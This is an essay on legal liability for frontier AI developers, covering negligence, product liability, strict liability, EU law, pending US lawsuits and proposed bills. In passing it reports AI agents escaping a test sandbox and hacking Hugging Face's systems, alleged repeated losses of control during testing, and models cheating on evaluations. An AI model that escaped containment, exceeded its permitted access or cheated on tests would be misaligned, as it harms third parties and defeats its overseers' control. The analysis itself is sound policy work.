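Large customers have begun to complain too. Steve Cahillane, chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz, said at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in early December that he wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility in those who are creating these models". He admitted he wasn't sure who should pay for attacks. Kraft Heinz now holds its cybersecurity meeting weekly instead of monthly, so it already bears some of the burden. In CNA's *Scary pace of AI needs more intelligent oversight, less self-policing*,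 he objects that the people making fortunes from AI are often the ones warning that it may wipe out civilisation.

Carol Tomé, who runs the delivery company UPS, was more willing to share responsibility. UPS holds 70 petabytes of data, and she said she would feel "very responsible" if something happened to it. She wanted accountability to match responsibility and thought who should be accountable would depend on the situation, which is close to Calabresi's view.

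Amin Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, compared the question to whether computer manufacturers should be liable when someone uses their devices to cause harm. The comparison is partly reasonable for a criminal who misuses a model, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and cut off a customer during an attack, whereas a manufacturer doesn't see what its customers type. The comparison fails for a developer's own tests, which involve no customer. It fits published weights best, because the developer loses control of them much as a manufacturer loses control of a computer after selling it. Even then, a model may break into a third party's systems while carrying out an innocent instruction, which computers don't usually do.

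### Prison and personal liability for executives

A company's shareholders pay its fines, so an executive may gain personally from a decision that is bad for the company. Suppose an early launch would raise the value of an executive's shares by $50 million but carries a 10% chance of a $900 million fine, which makes the expected fine $90 million. If he owns 1% of the company, his share of the expected fine is $900,000, so he should launch if he cares only about money. The company can often cover his civil damages or buy insurance for them too, but he would have to serve a prison sentence himself.

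Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". Florida's attorney general has sued Altman as well as OpenAI, though the suit is civil. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said in the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) that anyone creating AI that does illegal things "should either face liability or criminal sanction".

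Khanna's own plan is more specific. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). A new agency would have auditors inside every frontier laboratory, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, which relays his CNBC interview. Developers would face criminal penalties if they "disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems" or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system.

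Unlike punishment for causing a disaster, these offences would let prosecutors act before anyone was hurt. But developers sometimes have good reasons to disable safeguards. OpenAI disabled them for its July test, and a company that never tests a model without its refusals won't learn what a thief could do with it. Khanna's agency could solve this by approving such tests in advance and setting the containment they need.

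Sanders and Casar would go further. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* reports that people who break their proposed ban on superintelligence could spend up to 20 years in prison, as they might for illegally developing a nuclear weapon. One weakness in the comparison is that an engineer knows when he is building a nuclear weapon, whereas laboratories don't agree on what counts as superintelligence, which is a problem because people must be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids.

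One objection to all these plans is that fear of prosecution will lead people to hide problems. The Indian Express carries a report that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security during tests and that the company ignored them. Such warnings, if written down, would help a prosecutor, so a company that fears prosecution might discourage staff from writing them. A law on AI could protect prompt reports, as American aviation does. NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. The law could also punish concealment, which courts can already do. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of covering up a data breach, and he received three years' probation.

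Senior people may also escape blame that falls on their juniors. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, American prosecutors charged only one individual, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Large organisations spread decisions among so many people that the chief executive can often claim not to have known. British banking rules have addressed this since 2016 by requiring banks to record which senior manager is responsible for each area. AI developers could easily do the same, since Anthropic's policy already requires its chief executive and a designated officer to approve risk reports.

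The further an executive is from the engineers, the harder it is to prove intent. American food and drug law avoids this problem by punishing managers who had the power to prevent a violation but didn't. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse although he had told subordinates to deal with the problem. In 2015, two egg producers received three months in prison under the same rule after a salmonella outbreak. Sentences that short might be fair for an AI executive who neglected an obvious danger. Ten years would be fair only for someone who knowingly deceived a regulator or defied an order to stop, which is why the FRONTIER Act's longest sentences require a willful breach.

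## Liability for carelessness and defective products

Sending an executive to prison does not compensate victims, so a hospital that wants money for the damage an AI agent did to its records usually has to bring a claim under tort law, the branch of civil law that lets people sue over harm caused by others, even strangers. State judges made most American tort law, and it applies to AI developers without any new statute.

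The most common claim is negligence. The victim must prove that the developer had a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that courts compensate harm of that kind. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a developer could plausibly lose such a case if a model escaped during a test, if it robbed bank accounts while carrying out an innocent instruction, or if a criminal was able to misuse it because the developer had skipped reasonable safeguards. Their example of an escape, published two years before the Hugging Face breach, is a computer worm that a model writes during a test and that gets out of the test environment. They found little if any case law on general-purpose models, so much depends on how judges adapt rules from other kinds of accident.

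### Duty, and crimes committed by others

A company whose activity could physically injure people or damage property generally owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably endangers. A developer whose own agents wrecked a hospital's equipment would have trouble denying that duty. It could contest the duty more easily if a criminal caused the harm.

A Florida federal court is now considering such a case. Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that OpenAI asked the court on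 25 November to dismiss the amended suits too.

The outcome may depend on what OpenAI did wrong, if anything. American law rarely requires anyone to warn strangers about another person's crime, but it much more readily holds a company responsible when its own product made a crime more likely. The same distinction would matter if a model had taught someone to make a pathogen.

Courts used to treat a crime as an intervening cause that broke the link between a company's carelessness and the victim's injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to do so only if the company could not have foreseen the crime. AI developers publish warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it is hard to argue that they could not foresee those crimes. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability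 would be bad for society. Courts in different states could therefore disagree about whether a developer is liable for a terrorist attack.

Judges also sometimes limit a duty because the harm is so large. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a man sued New York's electricity company after falling on a dark staircase during the 1977 blackout. The company had been grossly negligent, but the state's highest court barred his claim because his landlord was the customer for the staircase lighting and the court feared liability to millions of people. If a judge reasoned the same way about an AI catastrophe, the developer would be more likely to avoid liability the more people it had harmed.

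### When omitting a safeguard is careless

To prove breach, the victim must show that the developer took less than reasonable care. The best-known definition comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while nobody was on board to look after it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that omitting a precaution is careless when

$$B < P \times L,$$

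where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $L$ is the loss, and $P$ is best read as the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of that loss.

Suppose a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $20 billion loss by 0.5 percentage points. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm (0.005 × $20 billion), so a developer that left it out would be careless. If it cut the chance by only 0.2 points, it would prevent $40 million, and the developer could reasonably do without it. The safeguard breaks even at 0.25 points. The same calculation applies to delaying a release, but here it is made for one safeguard and after the harm has occurred. The inputs are just as hard to measure.

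Courts rarely have such numbers. Judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done, without giving them an equation. Jurors also know that the disaster happened, which makes it seem more likely than it did beforehand. Developers' risk reports and safety cases may now supply some estimates, but companies have reason to be nervous about writing them. In an experiment published by the economist Kip Viscusi in 2000, mock jurors gave companies no credit for carefully weighing costs against risks.

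To prove carelessness, the victim needs to identify only one cheap precaution that the company should have taken. In the July breach, the obvious candidate is the monitoring that OpenAI added afterwards, which caught the escape on a replay of the records. American courts generally don't accept improvements made after an accident as proof of carelessness, because that would discourage companies from making them. They may accept an improvement as evidence that the precaution was feasible, if the company disputes this. The victim would still have to show that a careful developer would have had such monitoring in July.

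### Custom and published policies as the standard

Without numbers, courts look for other signs of what reasonable care requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts treat a failure to follow an industry's usual safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, and that a breach of a safety statute may be conclusive. Published safety frameworks can therefore have legal effects that the developers did not intend. If every leading developer tests whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, a developer that skips the test will struggle to defend itself.

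A company's breach of its own policy is weaker evidence of carelessness. Courts usually let jurors consider it but don't treat it as proof, since a company that promises more than the law requires should not be worse off than one that promises nothing. The state laws that require large developers to follow their own frameworks strengthen the plaintiff's case, but they also give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, since a promise to use "best judgment" is much harder to break than a promise to stop.

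Industry custom can also be too lax. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that the state has singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. In a negligence case, that would show that the problem is common, but not that any lab was handling it carefully enough.

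### Proving that the model made the difference

Causation is probably the hardest element when a criminal has used a model. Suppose an attacker has a 3% chance of success without the model and a 4% chance with it. If the attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is

$$\frac{4\% - 3\%}{4\%} = 25\%.$$

A civil court normally requires a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm. Without other evidence of what the model contributed, the victims lose unless the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Yet if a successful attack would cause a $20 billion loss, raising that chance by one percentage point adds $200 million of expected harm per attempt. A safeguard costing $20 million would be well worth having if it prevented that increase, but the threat of a negligence suit would give the developer no reason to buy it.

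Records of the conversation could change the result, for example by showing that the attacker was stuck until the model corrected a mistake. But victims may never learn that anyone used AI, let alone which model. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women could not identify the maker of the drug that had harmed them, so California's Supreme Court divided liability among manufacturers according to market share. Those manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas AI models differ in abilities and safeguards, so market share would be a poor guide to which one helped an attacker.

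### Losses that courts do not compensate

Courts readily award compensation for injuries and damaged property. They usually refuse when a stranger's carelessness has cost someone only money, which lawyers call pure economic loss. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued for the income they lost when their customers left. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property.

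Much of the harm from a large cyberattack would be financial loss without physical damage. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, for example, shops across the country would lose sales. American courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

This weakens the incentive that the Hand formula is supposed to create. In the earlier example, suppose victims can recover only $2 billion of the $20 billion loss. The $50 million safeguard still prevents $100 million of expected harm, but it saves the developer only $10 million in expected damages. A developer that cares only about money will leave it out, even though doing so is careless under the formula.

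### Defective design

Victims can also sue under product liability law, which covers products that differ from the maker's own specification, have dangerous designs, or lack adequate warnings. Most claims about AI models would concern design, since every customer gets the same model.

Product liability for defective designs resembles negligence, though it is often called strict. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the Third Restatement of 1998, an influential guide for American judges, moved design cases to a "risk-utility" test. Under that test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

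Suppose an agent that manages prescriptions sometimes changes a dose by mistake. If a confirmation step would cost clinics $200,000 a year in staff time and prevent $1 million in injuries, the design without it is defective. An injured patient could fairly easily show that this alternative was practical. It would be harder to show that the developer should have trained the model differently, because nobody can predict what else a change in training will alter. A rival's results may help show this. For example, Gray Swan found wide gaps in cheating between models, which is some evidence that a less dishonest design was available.

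Some states shift more of the burden of proof to the company. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This gives the critics who want developers to bear the burden of proof part of what they want, but only after someone is hurt.

Courts have not settled whether software is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that the most common answer was no, unless the software was part of a physical object. That may be changing. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the law protecting websites from liability for users' posts did not block a suit over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The ruling did not decide whether Snap was liable, though Ball, who cites the case, writes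 that the courts found it liable. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products nationwide.

Even that would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because product liability applies to products that a company has supplied to someone, and OpenAI had not yet released the model that did most of the hacking. Negligence is the more natural claim for accidents during testing.

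### The European directive

The European Union has already decided that software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it governs products that reach the market after that date. (Ball writes that Europe's liability rules do not apply to AI systems. The European Commission did withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, but the Product Liability Directive survived.)

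A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges can order the company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. An outsider's main problem in suing a developer is that the developer holds nearly all the evidence, and these rules address that problem.

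The directive leaves out a good deal:

| Covered | Left out |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Purely financial loss |
| Damage to private property | Damage to property used only for work |
| Loss of personal data files | Loss of data used for professional purposes |
| Claims by individuals | Claims by companies for their own losses |
| Commercial software | Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity |

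If an AI-assisted attack cut off a city's electricity, residents injured during the blackout could claim under the directive, but a factory that lost a week's production could not. The factory, like a company in Hugging Face's position, would have to rely on the ordinary law of the country concerned. A developer may also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can remove this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for models whose behaviour surprises the people who trained them.

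### Lawsuits and inquiries in the United States

The leading cases about dangerous AI development mostly ask judges for orders against the developers, with compensation for victims in the background.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main legal basis | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June; motion on 28 September | Consumer protection, negligence, defective design, public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without outside safeguards and approval |
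| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology | 29 September | Unfair competition, based on a hacking law | An order keeping OpenAI's technology out of other people's computers |
| Eight other states | 14 October | Consumer protection | Penalties; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can align them with human values |
| Four non-profits, against five developers | 12 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | No further development of the most advanced models |
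| California | 16 November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties and surrender of profits |

#### Florida's motion

Florida's case comes closest to an ordinary tort suit. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn among the claims. The suit arose from ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and its conversations with a man accused of a university shooting. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September.

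The attorney general, James Uthmeier, then asked the state court for the temporary halt to new models. His 39-page motion quotes people at OpenAI on the dangers. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) describes five other requests, including a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

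The consumer law Uthmeier relies on provides for orders "effective throughout the state", as Tom's Hardware notes, but OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Florida judge could therefore more safely restrict what OpenAI sells to Floridians than what it trains elsewhere. The evidence about children also supports the requests about minors much better than it does a halt to model development.

#### California's complaint

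The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on the July breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. He alleges that the company broke its internal policies, missed signs of earlier escapes, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he proves these allegations, they would also be strong evidence of a breach of duty in a negligence suit. OpenAI says it has been open about its investigation and has worked constructively with his office.

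Bonta also complains about the company's response to his subpoenas. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that his office served one in October and OpenAI promised then to provide information about the incident. According to the complaint, the company sent mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Internal records from May and June would probably matter more than anything OpenAI has published, because they would show who knew about the earlier escapes and what those people did.

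The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted only the 80 admitted losses of control, the two named defendants would pay a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The count could be far higher if each misleading statement to a customer is a violation. A California appeals court used that basis in 2022 to uphold about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. An order to change how OpenAI tests models, or to hand over profits, could also cost much more than the penalties for the 80 incidents. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported the filing.

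#### The non-profits' suits

Hugging Face has the most straightforward claim over the July breach, but it indicated that it would not sue. Tyler Whitmer, founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, decided that "somebody" should and sued OpenAI, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls his suit "completely without merit".

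Whitmer has two obstacles. First, California's hacking law concerns deliberate access, so he has to connect the agents' conduct to something OpenAI knew or intended. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that his group accuses the company of knowing its agents were out of control. Second, since 2004 private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's unfair competition law only if they lost money or property, and his group says that, as far as it knows, it has not been hacked.

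The state's Supreme Court relaxed that requirement in 2023 when it let a medical association sue because it had diverted staff time to fight the practice it complained of. The four non-profits suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX seem to have this ruling in mind. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development* reports their claim that they diverted resources from planned work to deal with the harm from AI. That claim might give them standing to sue, but persuading a judge to halt a national industry under a state business law will be considerably harder.

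#### The other states and the Federal Trade Commission

*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that each of the eight states sued in its own courts. The states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users. A ruling on whether a chatbot's design was unreasonably risky could influence later cases about catastrophes, even though the harms are very different.

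A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission is also looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. For a first unfair or deceptive practice, the commission can usually obtain an order to stop but not a fine.

### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

Judges may take years to resolve these questions, and most tort claims settle before producing a ruling that others can follow. Legislators could answer some of them sooner. On 7 October, Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties have the most to gain from a change because they have no contract with the developer and no access to its records. Cantwell released her framework on catastrophic risks the same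 day (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Like Trahan's other proposals, the CLAIM Act will need support in the Congress that sits from January.

Illinois, by contrast, considered a bill that would have shielded developers that had published safety reports from liability, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, SB 3444, in April 2026. A developer that should have noticed an escape but didn't would have been careless rather than reckless, so the bill would have protected it. The July breach might well have been such a case.

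SB 3444 would also have let a developer qualify for the liability shield with reports it wrote itself, so a company with lax standards could have kept its protection by describing them accurately. In July, Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits. Under the state's rules, SB 3444 lapses if it has not passed when the current General Assembly ends in January.

### Ball's case for limiting liability

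Ball makes one of the more careful arguments for a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. He notes that American software companies have faced very few tort claims, because software rarely injures anyone physically, there is no agreed standard of care for programmers, and customers accept contracts that disclaim liability. He thinks this freedom helped software drive American growth, and that tort liability could halt that growth. He points out that Covid vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches and social media all developed under some form of legal protection.

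Two of those examples support his argument less than they seem to. American law requires rocket launch companies to share risk with their partners through waivers, but also to carry insurance for injuries to bystanders. A federal fund compensates some people injured by Covid vaccines. In both cases Congress limited lawsuits but gave injured people another way to be compensated, which a bare safe harbour for AI would not do.

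Research on innovation partly supports both sides. Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that moderate product liability costs were associated with more innovation by American manufacturers, presumably because companies invested in safer products, while very high costs were associated with less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later studied the suppliers of plastics for medical implants, whose legal risk rose sharply around 1990. Innovation in implants fell because suppliers did not want to sell to implant makers. Ball has less reason to worry about liability itself than about liability so large or unpredictable that suppliers leave the market.

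He doubts that AI will keep software's protection much longer, and is unsure that it should. He asks whether a small business with no technical expertise ought to bear the cost of an error it could not have foreseen. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that the government license and oversee private bodies that would certify developers who volunteer. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

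This is a better deal for the public than SB 3444, because an outsider would have to approve the developer's practices. The developer could still be held liable for accidents in its own tests, which involve no customer. This approach would also answer Ball's complaint that nobody knows what reasonable care means, because the certifier would have to define it in writing.

Van der Merwe and colleagues agree with Ball that tort law is slow and uneven, and they would probably prefer regulation if they had to choose. But they want legislators to be careful about letting compliance remove liability. Courts normally treat a company's compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient, so the company still has a reason to address dangers the regulator has missed. Full protection from liability would remove that reason once the company was certified. Regulators and certifiers may also grow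 too close to the industry, while judges and juries in fifty states would be harder for a company to win over.

A legislature could give certified developers a presumption of reasonable care instead of immunity. A victim could overturn the presumption with evidence that the company had hidden a danger from the certifier or ignored a warning from its own staff. Careful developers would get much of the predictability that Ball wants, but a developer that saw its agents escape after it was certified could no longer use the certificate as a defence.

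## Liability without fault for catastrophic harm

A developer that took reasonable care normally wins a negligence case, which leaves the victims to bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer pays no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, and blasting is the standard example. Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a model jury instruction, makes a blasting company liable for the damage it causes "regardless of the amount of care used".

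Liability without fault for dangerous things that escape goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The court held that anyone who kept something likely to do mischief if it escaped had to pay for the damage when it did. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) that lawyers could apply this rule to a company that loses control of software it was supposed to keep in a sandbox.

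Under strict liability, the law tolerates an activity but makes the company "pay its way", a phrase a federal judge quoted in *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp* (1991).

### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

The test for liability without fault comes from the Restatements, the guides to tort law that American judges often follow. The Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors for judges to weigh. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) quotes them in full.

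| Factor | Blasting | Training and releasing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Flying debris and shock waves | Agents have escaped from tests; nobody has measured the risk of a disaster |
| Any harm likely to be great | Deaths and wrecked buildings | Possibly mass deaths, but none so far |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Debris can land in the wrong place despite every precaution | Disputed |
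| Not in common usage | Few people handle explosives | Few companies train such models, but a great many people use them |
| Unsuited to the place | Worse near houses | Hard to apply to software |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Builders need it for tunnels and mines | Disputed |

The Third Restatement, as reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's course materials, sets only two conditions for liability without fault. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Handling nuclear waste meets both conditions because few firms do it and precautions can't remove all the danger.

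Victims must still prove causation under strict liability. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, a blasting case (reproduced in Open Casebook), Maine's highest court adopted the Second Restatement's strict liability rule but sent the case back to the trial court because the parties disagreed about whether the blasts had damaged the plaintiffs' property. Strict liability would therefore not help victims of an attack who could show only a 25% chance that the harm would not have occurred without a model.

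### Whether care can remove the risk

Courts decide many cases solely on whether reasonable care would have removed the danger, according to vLex's *Section 16.35 Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016). The best-known example, and the subject of Sykes' article, is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer strictly liable because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness.

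A high risk of terrible harm is not enough by itself to justify liability without fault, as Judge Pearson wrote in a separate opinion in *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a case about a gas leak. *Strict Liability* (1999) found the doctrine nearly extinct because courts so often assume that reasonable care would remove the danger.

Developers have helped plaintiffs somewhat by admitting that their safeguards are imperfect. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) argues for strict liability partly because AI's creators concede that they don't know what it can do. Porcaro also builds on the industry's own statements that models keep getting better at hacking and that no guardrail is complete. He calls the Hugging Face breach "a perfect example".

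The incident is arguably a better example of carelessness, since the monitoring that OpenAI added afterwards might have stopped the agents in time. The more convincingly a plaintiff shows that monitoring would have stopped them, the harder it is to argue that care can't remove the risk.

Criminal misuse is also hard to fit under the Third Restatement, because courts applying its test must assume that "all actors" take reasonable care. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen is not taking reasonable care, so a judge could attribute the danger to the terrorist rather than to the model's release. American courts have generally refused to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous for similar reasons. But when thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage in 1973, Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies that kept the explosives strictly liable. The theft of a model's weights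 would resemble the Alaskan case, and misuse by a paying customer would be closer to the handgun cases, but the doctrine fits best when a developer's own AI agent escapes.

### Common usage, value and physical harm

Under the Alaskan opinion, explosives are not in common usage because relatively few people handle them, however much construction depends on them. Relatively few people train frontier models either, so training also meets this condition. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and leading advocate of strict liability for AI, considers this clear from the enormous computing power required, "at least with current technology". Using a chatbot, however, is about as common as driving, so a judge would first have to decide whether the dangerous activity was training, release or use.

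Shavell (2024) thinks courts should stop limiting strict liability to uncommon activities, a restriction he says seems to have been invented in the first Restatement. It exempts hunting, construction and gas transmission, however dangerous they are. For AI, strict liability could perversely disappear once training dangerous models became cheap enough for many people to do it.

Under the Second Restatement, a developer could argue that the value of its model outweighs the danger. That is a poor reason to excuse it from liability, because valuable activities can best afford to pay for the harm they cause. *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) notes that the Third Restatement no longer treats value as a direct factor.

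The limit to physical harm matters more. Copying Hugging Face's datasets caused no injury or physical damage, so strict liability would probably not cover it. Porcaro admits that a case about stolen data or lost money "isn't a slam-dunk", though he can imagine judges extending the rule, especially when a cyberattack has physical consequences.

Desai writes that AI programs "likely fit" the standard. Weil is more cautious. He believes the evidence supports strict liability, but he calls applying it to any software project "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and doesn't expect judges to do so by mechanically applying existing cases. He is probably right, given how often courts have found that care would be enough. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points to an easier route, which is for a state legislature to tell its courts to apply strict liability to certain AI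 harms.

### The precedent of early aviation

About twenty states adopted a model law of 1922 that made aircraft owners liable for damage on the ground without proof of carelessness. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, cites this precedent in a New York Times editorial that DT Next reprinted. The first Restatement of Torts also treated flying as ultrahazardous in 1938.

Strict liability in aviation faded as flying became safer and more common. The organisation that drafted the model law withdrew it in 1943, most states that had adopted the rule repealed it, and courts generally returned to negligence. A few states, including New Jersey, have kept it. Aviation grew quickly under strict liability, although nobody knows whether it would have grown faster without it. The precedent suggests that a legislature could adopt strict liability for frontier AI temporarily and review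 it once developers can show that ordinary care controls the risk.

### How much risky activity to undertake

The economic case for strict liability depends on the difference between how carefully a company does something and how much of it the company does. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court considers whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects negligence cases about AI to be equally narrow, and to leave out whether a developer should have trained or deployed the system at all.

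Suppose a developer can run ten hacking tests on an autonomous model. It takes every reasonable precaution, but each test still has a 0.1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage to outsiders, so the expected harm is $5 million per test. Four of the tests are worth $8 million each to the developer, and the other six are worth $3 million each.

| Rule | Tests run | Value to the developer | Expected harm to others | Net gain |
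|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 10 | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| Strict liability | 4 | $32 million | $20 million | $12 million |

A careful developer never pays damages under negligence, so it runs every test that has any value to it. Under strict liability, it runs only the four tests that are worth more to it than the harm they might cause. The developer makes that comparison itself, so no judge has to decide which tests were worthwhile. This result depends on the developer being able to pay the $5 billion.

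Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to invent new precautions. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that under negligence, a company is rewarded only for adopting safety practices that are already well established. Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident, so it gains from any measure that prevents one, including those no court would have known to require.

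Porcaro adds that judges and juries would not have to interpret the latest research to decide what a reasonable laboratory would have done. That would make their work easier, but they would still have to decide whether the model caused the harm, which can require as much technical evidence as deciding whether its developer was careless.

### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) is a model bill that any state could adopt. It would settle the common-law argument over whether developing, training and releasing frontier models is abnormally dangerous by declaring that it is. Tsalidis (2026) published the bill on 24 July in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*.

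| Subject | Rule in the ARCH Act |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, over $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who pays | Every frontier developer in the "chain of development", jointly |
| Published weights | Liability for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release |
| Who is exempt | Independent deployers, resellers, cloud providers, toolmakers and users, among others |
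| Contracts | Cannot waive victims' claims or make customers cover the developer's liability |
| Time limit for suing | Six years after the victim discovered, or should have discovered, the injury |

The deaths needed to meet the bill's threshold can come from a single event or from all of one developer's models over twelve months, so a hundred separate deaths from bad medical advice could together count as a catastrophe. To show this, a bereaved family would need to find out about the other 99 deaths. For infrastructure, the bill sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, so courts would have to decide how long a power cut or a hospital outage must last to be "significant".

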